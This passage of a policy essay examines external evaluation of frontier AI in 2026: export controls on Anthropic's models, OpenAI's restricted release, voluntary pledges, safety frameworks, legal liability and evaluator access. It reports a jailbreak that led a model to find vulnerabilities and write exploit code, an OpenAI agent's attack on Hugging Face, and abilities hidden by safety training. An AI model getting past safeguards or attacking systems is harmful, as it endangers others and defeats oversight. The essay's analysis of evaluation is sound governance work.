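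Lutnick wrote in the letter that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use the models, but he did not identify a specific flaw. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw.

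Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in downplaying the finding, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts with less to gain signed an open letter supporting its position.

The legal basis for the order to Anthropic was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. One export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department does regularly send companies private letters requiring a licence for dealings with particular customers,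 mostly over sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. It calls the breadth of the order to Anthropic unprecedented.

Other experts doubted that the law applied to the case at all. A customer who uses Fable 5 over the internet never receives a copy of it, and the export regulations do not control remote access. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so the government didn't have to defend its interpretation of the law.

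The two sides talked almost daily. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted American organisations to use Mythos 5, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more of programmers' harmless requests.

*US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also agreed to look for and address security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with officials on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed.

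### A request to OpenAI

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed, and began a limited preview on 26 June. According to a report in The Information, summarised in TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, the administration was to approve customers case by case.

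OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it limited the preview at the government's request. It objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default", arguing that this keeps good tools from the people who need them, including those defending computer networks. The announcement also described the phased release as a precaution, given uncertainty about what the model could do. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had been planning an open launch.

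CAISI did more testing over the next two weeks, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official rejected that description in a statement to Axios, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies" (*Scoop*, 2026). OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

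Altman said that day that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks, but gave no details (Smillie, 2026). He thought government testing was good as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick", and expected the next release to go more smoothly.

### The unpublished framework

The framework that the order called for might have clarified the process. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that it was complete but would not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House planned to discuss it with companies the next day. It had still not published the framework by mid-October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covered, who had access to it and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

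The last question matters a great deal to UK AISI, which depends on developers' consent. Before Fable 5's launch, it was able to work on the safeguards alongside the US government. If the framework gave American agencies the model first and UK AISI had to wait until they finished, it might have only a few days to test before release, or none. A ban on sharing would be worse. A developer would struggle to reassure UK AISI by citing terms it isn't allowed to disclose.

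Secrecy also makes the scheme hard to judge from outside. There are good reasons to classify a benchmark of how well models attack computer networks, but it is less clear why the deadlines or the rules for choosing trusted partners should be secret. Thomas and colleagues note that critics had already called the selection of partners in June unfair and opaque.

### Is this licensing?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that review is not voluntary in practice. He says the administration now decides what standards the most powerful models must meet, who receives them early and when they can be released to the public. In his view, no single step amounts to licensing, but together they do, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic and will treat the next request as an implicit threat.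 The Center is a left-leaning think tank that opposes the administration, but Sacks, who is on the other side of politics, gave much the same warning in May.

OpenAI's explanation is probably the best evidence for this view. The company said it accepted the limited preview because it believed this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". It would not have needed such a path if it had felt free to launch to everyone on 26 June.

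The White House can reply that OpenAI had a real choice. It could have launched GPT-5.6 to the public that day without breaking any licensing rule, whereas under a true licensing regime a release without permission is unlawful. OpenAI may also have cooperated for reasons other than fear, such as wanting more testing or good relations with a government that was still designing the process. And one order and one request, both in the same month, are limited evidence of a system.

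However, the official's statement goes too far. Contrary to the official's suggestion, section 3(c) does not "bar" licensing. It only states that section 3 does not authorise it. It was also untrue for part of June that developers needed no permission. In his first letter, Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for "an individually-validated license" (News Times, 2026, quoting Bloomberg's copy). When he lifted the controls, Lutnick announced that the government had worked with Anthropic to analyse and approve Fable 5, according to webindia123's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The White House denied a week later that it approved models.

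Conner seems right about the government's power, but "licensing" is less clearly the right name for it. An ordinary licensing system tells applicants what they must show, whom they must convince and how long the decision will take. Anthropic and OpenAI had none of this in June. They faced something closer to an occasional veto, which may be worse for a developer than a licence. Officials could use it when a model worried them and withdraw it when they felt reassured.

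Conner and Anthropic object to how the government acted, not to the government stopping a dangerous release. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Bills that would establish a proper process are now before Congress.

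### Which duties the developers came under

Under both CAISI's agreements and the June order, the government needed a developer's consent to access its models. But after the export controls, Anthropic publicly committed to give the government expanded early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised staff and computing power to help with the testing. Some of this continued its earlier cooperation. Lutnick could bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic failed to keep the commitments in his letter, so Anthropic would take a considerable risk by refusing to work with officials on its next model.

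The companies disclosed information almost entirely to the government. Anthropic has to report malicious activity to officials and has promised to notify them of significant jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards). Anthropic chose to publish its account of the Amazon finding, but the public has no list of OpenAI's "many changes", so it can't tell whether CAISI found a serious fault.

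Both companies changed something in response to concerns, though they had no general duty to answer CAISI's findings with a fix or a reason. Anthropic explained to the government in detail that weaker models could do the same things, but it still had to build a new classifier before it got Fable 5 back.

The two cases differ most in whether the company was obliged to comply. If the 2018 Act covers remote access, Anthropic had a legal duty to obey the Commerce Department from 12 to 30 June. OpenAI complied with a request it had no legal duty to obey, and the only sanction it faced for refusing was whatever it thought officials might do next. The June order gave the government no power to compel either company.

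Neither company had a good way to appeal. OpenAI had no formal decision to challenge, since the White House maintains that it never made one. Anthropic did have a decision to challenge, but most actions under the 2018 Act are exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for contesting a federal agency's decision in court. Anthropic could perhaps have argued that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but that would have taken time while its two best models were offline and it was preparing to go public. It negotiated instead, and the models were back online in under three weeks.

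### Following an evaluation or yielding to an official

At first glance, Anthropic seems to have responded to an external evaluation as a developer should. Outsiders found a flaw in a filter, and Anthropic withdrew the product, fixed the filter, had a government body test the fix and then relaunched the product. This roughly matches the first row of the table in the opening section, except that Anthropic also withdrew the product.

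Anthropic withdrew the model because a cabinet member told it to, not because the evaluation called for it. Amazon's researchers reported a technique, and there is no public sign that they asked for a recall. Anthropic disputed the finding throughout. According to Anthropic, CAISI, the government's own evaluator, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

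One way to distinguish following an evaluation from obeying the government is to ask what the developer could have said to change the outcome. If a developer shows that a test was flawed or the risk was small, a good evaluator will revise the recommendation. Officials can also be open to evidence, and the daily technical meetings suggest that these were, but they can have other motives too. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Just Security reports speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out. The government also approached OpenAI two weeks after its order to Anthropic, which counts somewhat against that theory, although it sent OpenAI a request rather than an order.

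OpenAI's case is more mixed. It agreed to limit the release before CAISI had finished testing, so that decision was a concession to officials who wanted time. It may well have made its later changes in response to real findings. If so, the pressure helped by giving CAISI two more weeks and OpenAI a strong reason to listen.

Such pressure can also make evaluation less useful to developers. Anthropic had its safeguards tested before launch and reportedly received the government's approval, but lost the model three days later over a finding it considered minor. Another developer might conclude that passing the tests offers little protection, or that it should be more cautious about inviting outsiders to look for flaws.

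Anthropic's remedy is an agreed scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a technique on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes and how easily someone could discover it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure. A scale written by developers will attract suspicion, and it could restrain officials only if they accepted it. But it would at least give both sides a way to argue about whether a finding justifies a recall, which they did not have on 12 June.

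## What have developers promised, and can anyone hold them to it?

Since 2023, leading developers have joined four pledges that mention outside testing, and many have published safety frameworks. None of the pledges commits a developer to follow an evaluator's recommendations, and the frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI leave the release decision with the company. A few of these promises might be enforceable under general law, such as the rules on deceptive advertising, but usually only after someone has suffered a loss.

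### The joint pledges

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first pledge to the Biden White House in July 2023. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists their eight commitments. In the first, the companies promise internal and external red-teaming (adversarial testing) that draws on "independent domain experts". In the sixth, they promise to publish a report on each significant new model, including the results of the adversarial tests they used to judge whether it was fit for release. They may leave out evaluations of dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

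The commitment amounts to a loose duty to give experts access and a somewhat firmer duty of disclosure. Each company picks the experts and decides how much they see. The commitment doesn't state when testing must happen, although the White House's fact sheet, archived in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, includes a promise to test before release. Companies promised to report alarming results, but not to act on them.

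The pledge also applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so, read literally, it did not cover a new model that only matched GPT-4. Eight more companies joined in September, and the text they signed, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), set the threshold at the company's own best model instead. Apple joined in July 2024. xAI and Mistral never did, nor did any Chinese developer. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force, so a company could now argue that the EU's and California's laws have ended them, at least in part.

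The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, went further by including a duty of compliance. Sixteen companies signed at first, including xAI, Mistral and China's Zhipu but not DeepSeek or Alibaba, and four more joined later. Under the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company sets thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable. In the extreme, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risk below them. But the company itself judges whether it has crossed the thresholds.

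Outside evaluators have a smaller part in the Seoul text. Companies' risk assessments should consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate", but a company could read an evaluator's report, disagree with it and not explain why. Companies must also explain how outsiders are involved in assessing their models, "if at all", so a company that involved none could comply by saying so.

The third pledge is an accord that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised "robust internal controls", an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. The committee is the closest any of the pledges comes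 to a duty to respond, because it requires senior people to read what outsiders found. But the committee belongs to the company, and the auditor assesses the controls, not whether a particular model is ready for release.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the parties announced no way of enforcing it. The accord left open turning its steps into law "over time". Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it.

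Nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call on 9 November, according to the list in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Developers commit to "support the evaluation of models by qualified independent evaluators", but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The last condition probably lets developers that already work with evaluators carry on as before, and it may let others cite their existing practice as a reason not to start.

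Another passage contains a much stronger commitment. The signatories promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities", supported by independent evaluation. If a government adopted a standard that barred a model's release until an evaluator had cleared it, the companies would have promised to obey. But Britain, which signed, has no such standard, and the call doesn't specify which country's authorities count when a company sells one model in many countries. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacks means of enforcement.

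OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed in Paris. Google, Meta, xAI, Amazon and the American and Chinese governments did not. Google, Meta and xAI had accepted an external auditor in Washington six weeks earlier, so not signing doesn't show that they reject outside review altogether.

| Pledge | Access | Disclosure | Response | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | External red-teaming by experts the company chooses | Public report with results of adversarial tests | No | No |
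| Seoul, May 2024 | External red-teaming, as a current best practice | How outsiders are involved, "if at all" | Weak: consider results "as appropriate" | With the company's own thresholds |
| White House, September 2026 | An external auditor of the company's controls | To a committee of the board | Partial: the committee evaluates the auditors' reports | No |
| Paris, November 2026 | Support for independent evaluators "where appropriate" | Known risks, and non-sensitive findings in a standard format | No | With national safety standards, not with evaluators' findings |

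If the developer with the faulty hacking filter had signed all four, it would have to consider the evaluator's report and publish something about the failed test. Its board committee might ask questions, particularly if the auditor had heard about the problem. But the developer could launch on schedule without fixing the filter and still keep every promise in the table, unless the failure pushed the model over one of the developer's own thresholds or broke a national standard.

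### What the companies' own frameworks add

A more exact promise would have to come from the company's own framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has a section on external review covering the choice of reviewers, their access and what a review contains. The reviewers examine Anthropic's Risk Reports, so they can criticise the company's reasoning as well as its test results.

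In April, Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust to request a review of these reports and to approve the reviewers. The change makes it harder for managers to choose a friendly reviewer, or to avoid a review that the Trust wants. A critical review could also influence the board and the Trust when a report needs their approval, though the reviewer still has no vote.

OpenAI keeps outside tests more separate from its Preparedness Framework. *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes them as a supplement to the evaluations the company runs under the framework. OpenAI has supported outside tests on early versions of its models since GPT-4, and lets the testers use their own methods. For GPT-5, the tests covered subjects such as deception, offensive hacking and the planning of laboratory work. For Astra, OpenAI said it would work with government agencies and "select AI safety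 organizations" to test the model's capabilities, which commits it to some outside testing but lets it choose the testers.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend further evaluation or stronger protections to the company's leaders. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds an "ongoing commitment to reassess safeguards if new evidence emerges". An evaluator's finding would presumably count as new evidence, so this is fairly close to a duty to respond. But OpenAI could reassess its safeguards, decide they were good enough and never tell the evaluator why.

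In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation, including for "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements". Having two documents could matter in court, because California can fine a large developer for breaking its own frontier framework, and OpenAI might argue that only the newer document counts as that framework. If a court agreed, the California law would not cover a promise that appeared only in the Preparedness Framework.

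METR published the fullest comparison covering Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in December 2025. It found "intentions" to set up some form of oversight in all twelve of the frameworks it studied, but some were worded much more firmly than others. Meta wrote that it "will stop development" if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk. xAI's policy set out thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", and METR did not list xAI among the eight companies with conditions for halting development. Google DeepMind's policy, then in version 3.0, defined its own "Critical Capability Levels", the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company took precautions.

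Companies can change even their firm promises. All twelve frameworks provide for updates, and the Seoul text allows companies' approaches to "evolve" if they publish their reasons. In the best-known case, Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped an earlier commitment to pause. The person who led the work acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for this. The blogger Zvi was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that the new policy's basic design principle was flexibility.

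Developers sometimes have good reason to change their commitments. A threshold set in 2023 may turn out to measure the wrong thing, and keeping it would not make a company any safer. But outsiders need to be able to tell whether a change corrects a mistake or weakens the commitment, and a company that can make either kind of change on its own authority hasn't committed itself to much.

### Two attempts to keep score

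Researchers have tried to measure whether companies kept these promises in one study, and how much the companies had promised in another.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that had signed the 2023 pledge. They broke its eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, including one for external red-teaming. They gave a company a point for each indicator if they found sufficient evidence in what the company itself had published by the end of 2024.

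The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The six highest-scoring companies were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, and each scored at least 60%.

A company with a low score in this study may still have kept its promises. Only the sixth commitment obliged companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it guards its weights. Some signers largely don't develop models, so the promise to protect model weights hardly suited them. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The study does show that the public often cannot tell whether a company has kept its promise, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to vague wording and partly to the absence of any monitoring. They suggest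 that companies publish a report six months after making a pledge, explaining what they did about each part of it.

High scores can also be misleading. A company could earn the point for external red-teaming and then ignore everything the red-teamers found. No indicator covers this, because companies did not pledge to act on the findings.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues from the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

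The standard is demanding. Aviation developed its rules over decades, largely by learning from crashes, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a field as young as AI. They also scored only written commitments, so a company gets no credit for doing more than it writes down. The 54% figure is harder to discount, because every practice behind it was already in some company's policy.

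The results on governance matter most for external evaluation. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development. It was often unclear who made the final decision or held a veto, so an evaluator with an alarming result might not know whom to convince.

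Both studies predate the policy changes of 2026. Anthropic's score in particular is for a framework that it has since replaced.

### A late model card and some missing frameworks

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how hard it can be to establish a breach. Google opened the model to the public in March 2025 but published its model card, a shorter kind of system card, about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. They objected to the delay and to how little the company had disclosed about outside testing. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that the model had undergone safety checks, including by UK AISI and other outside testers. It had earlier described the March version as experimental.

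The Seoul companies promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations, and to explain any part that outsiders played. But the text sets no deadline and neither includes nor excludes experimental releases. The parliamentarians were surely right about the purpose of the promise, because people who start using a model in March can't benefit from a report that appears in April. But Google could reply that it hadn't broken any of the terms. Nobody had the job of deciding who was right, so the dispute ended there.

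Some signers of the Seoul commitments appear never to have published a safety framework, a plainer failure that has attracted less attention. Each had promised to publish one by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. METR's December 2025 list of published frameworks omits six of the original sixteen signers: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi and Zhipu. METR may have missed one framework or judged that it didn't qualify, but probably not six. The commitments set no penalty for missing the deadline.

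### Can a court enforce a promise?

California's law covers a large developer's own framework. Anyone who wants to enforce other promises, including the joint pledges and announcements about particular models, has to rely on older, more general law.

Consumer-protection law is the most natural place to start, because the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. A statement generally counts as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. The FTC has long applied this rule to companies that broke their own privacy policies, and a safety framework is a similar document. If a developer advertised that independent experts test every model before release, then released one that no outsider had seen, the FTC would have a fairly good case.

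The FTC would have a much weaker case against a developer that had promised to consider outside findings "where appropriate", or that had openly amended its policy before the release. A first case of this kind also usually ends in an order, with fines only if the company later disobeys it. The FTC opened an investigation of OpenAI in 2023, but it concerned the handling of consumers' data and harm to consumers, for example from false statements about people. The agency may also be reluctant to police safety pledges. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI after the September accord, Duball noticed that he left out the FTC.

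Investors have a separate claim if a company misleads them. Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent have publicly traded shares, and Anthropic has issued a prospectus for a share sale. Under the general American rule against securities fraud, a buyer must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement about something important, and that this caused a loss. If the false statement is in the registration documents for a public offering, buyers generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

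Courts tend to dismiss vague statements such as "we take safety seriously" as ordinary corporate optimism. A specific false claim, such as that an outside evaluator had found no serious fault in a model, would carry much more legal risk for the company. Companies also protect themselves by warning investors. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that it may face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and that errors or misalignment in autonomous systems could cause real harm. Such warnings make it harder for investors to claim later that they weren't told of the risks. Even a successful securities case compensates shareholders, not the people a model has harmed.

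Contract law rarely helps, because the pledges are not contracts. The companies received nothing definite in return for them, and the public was not a party. The same promise can be enforceable if a developer puts it into an agreement with a customer or a government department. For instance, a bank's contract could require an independent evaluator to test each new model before the bank receives it, and the bank could sue if the developer broke that term.

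American courts will sometimes enforce a promise without a contract if someone reasonably relied on it and suffered as a result. Zvi's complaint about Anthropic roughly fits this description, but a legal claim would probably fail. The claimant would need to show a clear promise and a definite loss, such as a job they gave up, and Anthropic would reply that it had always called the policy voluntary and had changed it openly several times.

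An evaluator's report could matter most in a negligence claim. The claimant must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard and thereby caused them harm. If an evaluator had warned the developer about the fault that caused the harm, the developer would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. The claimant might also use the developer's own framework, or the joint pledges, as evidence of what a careful developer does. The developer would not have to follow every recommendation, but it would need a good reason for having rejected one that addressed that fault.

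Claimants have begun to test this. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI for negligence, among other things. They alleged that the company rushed safety testing of its GPT-4o model to launch ahead of Google. OpenAI denied that it caused his death. OpenAI also faces a class action in San Francisco over its agent's attack on Hugging Face. The suit relies on a Californian law against computer hacking and was pending at the end of September 2026.

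Neither claim depends on an external evaluator's warning or a broken pledge, and no court appears to have decided whether a frontier developer is liable for ignoring such a warning or breaking such a pledge. The Hugging Face case shows how a warning might come to light. Duball cites a New York Times report, based partly on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the attack. Those warnings came from inside the company, but a court could treat an evaluator's report similarly.

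This prospect gives a developer some reason to take findings seriously, but also some reason not to ask for them. A written warning that the company rejected could be damaging evidence against it, so a cautious lawyer might prefer that nobody had written it. A company that avoids outside testing for this reason also takes a risk, because a court could find that it was careless not to test.

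## How much independence and leverage do evaluators have?

Unless the European Commission uses its power to compel access, an evaluator can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, so it is in a weak position to insist on more time, a franker report or a later launch. If the two stop working together, the evaluator loses access to the model and perhaps to every later one, while the developer can find another evaluator or go ahead without one, losing at most some credibility.

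The hope of future work can influence an evaluator even if the developer never makes a threat. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) imagines an evaluator who writes a favourable report partly because he worries that the company won't invite him back. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1, a standard for independent testing from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, cannot deal with this. A standard can hardly forbid evaluators to hope for another invitation in the way that it can forbid them to own shares in a developer.

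Evaluators have some leverage. They can test a model after its release without anyone's permission, as METR did with DeepSeek's models. A well-known evaluator can also refuse bad terms and say so publicly, which would embarrass a developer that has promised outside testing. Few organisations can do this work well, so a developer may struggle to replace one. How much of this leverage an evaluator can use depends on the terms it has accepted, above all on what it may see and publish.

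### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things a developer can grant an evaluator: access to the model, information about it, and time. With "black-box" access, an evaluator can only ask the model questions and read its answers. "Grey-box" access adds a limited view of the model's workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. "White-box" access lets the evaluator examine the model's internal calculations and retrain it with methods the evaluator chooses.

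The difference matters most for rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand tries, an evaluator who asks the question 100 times has about a 90% chance of missing it. An evaluator who can read the model's probabilities could estimate the rate directly, at least if the answer is short. Grey-box access also allows fine-tuning (further training on the evaluator's own examples), which can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden.

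Charnock and colleagues combine the three elements into access levels, each of which includes everything in the level below.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers, the model's reasoning, versions without safety training, safety filters on or off | Topics in and left out of the training data, standing instructions to the model, how the safeguards work and perform | At least 20 business days |
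| AL2 | Fine-tuning, next-word probabilities, the safety filters' responses | How the developer ran its own tests, settings for tools | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Internal calculations, retraining by custom methods, full access to the safety filters | Full internal test reports, detailed breakdown of the training data, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and AL2 for a significant jump in capability, and think developers could offer AL2 today. AL3 might suit a step change in capability or a release decision that depends on the results. By that standard, a developer bound to follow an evaluation should give the evaluator far more access than outsiders usually get. When the paper appeared in January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had piloted white-box methods on a closed model.

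They also match the three levels to phrases in the EU's Code of Practice, which asks for "appropriate" access without defining it. On their reading, AL1 is the minimum a signatory must provide. Some evaluations in 2025 gave evaluators much less time than AL1 requires. Apollo Research and UK AISI, for instance, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, an evaluator can mostly run tests it already has. It can't build a new test around something odd it notices partway through, and it could make little use of hundreds of pages of internal documents.

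A longer test has drawbacks too. The developer must assign staff to it and may have to delay the launch. The model may also change so much over 20 business days that the evaluator reports on a version nobody will use.

The three levels don't cover payment, confidentiality or publication. An evaluator could have AL3 access and still be unable to tell anyone what it found.

### Anthropic's offer

Anthropic went further than this, at least on access. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced on 18 September that Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic, with the work led by Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Embedded evaluators have access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe a model during training, follow decisions about it and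 talk to staff.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The company was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic reasoned that it can't tell the public everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see this material and share evidence and "reasoned conclusions" with the public.

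Access during development addresses a weakness of testing just before launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught problems like OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier. Many risks also depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which an evaluator can't inspect by questioning a model. The argument about timing is sound, though Apollo has an interest in making it because it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

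Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic also stated in the Accenture announcement that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility", so Anthropic still makes the decisions, as it does under its own policy.

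OpenAI has been more cautious. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the agreements fell short of Sam Altman's September pledge to embed evaluators with the access of an employee.

### What METR could see and what it could print

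METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Under the terms of the assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR could also freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

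On the scale proposed by Charnock and colleagues, METR's access to information was probably close to AL3. In some respects it went further, because METR could talk to employees, which the scale doesn't cover. Its access to the model is harder to place. Employee-like access isn't the same as white-box access, because a company may not let most of its staff examine a model's internal calculations. But white-box access matters less for studying how fast a company is working than for testing whether a model can design a pathogen.

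The report came out only three weeks after Anthropic announced the new arrangement. METR had some background, though, because it had spent much of the previous year reviewing Anthropic's Risk Reports, using a narrower set of materials. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that for the earlier review of Anthropic's February report, METR saw five passages that the company had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

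Deep access can be valuable even when the public sees little of the evidence. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an example. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had greatly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two and probably too high, although it thought a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR could not have made this correction without the private report.

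The redactions still weaken METR's position. If Anthropic disputed a finding, METR would need its permission to publish the redacted evidence in reply. Anthropic said the redactions protected information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is reasonable, but the same right could cover evidence that was merely embarrassing. METR's main safeguard is that it is allowed to say when the redactions matter, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

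METR also limits what its own staff can share with each other, sorting confidential information into six levels (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. These rules presumably help persuade developers to give METR access, but they also leave a researcher with few people to check a surprising result with.

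The law professor Evelyn Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight and argues that an effective, transparent system needs more. METR's report, which came two weeks later, partly supports her. The arrangement gave outsiders much better access to the facts and let them correct the company in public. But Anthropic designed it, and readers must take much of the evidence on trust. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that, even with perfect access, such arrangements "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in development decisions.

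### Why developers limit access

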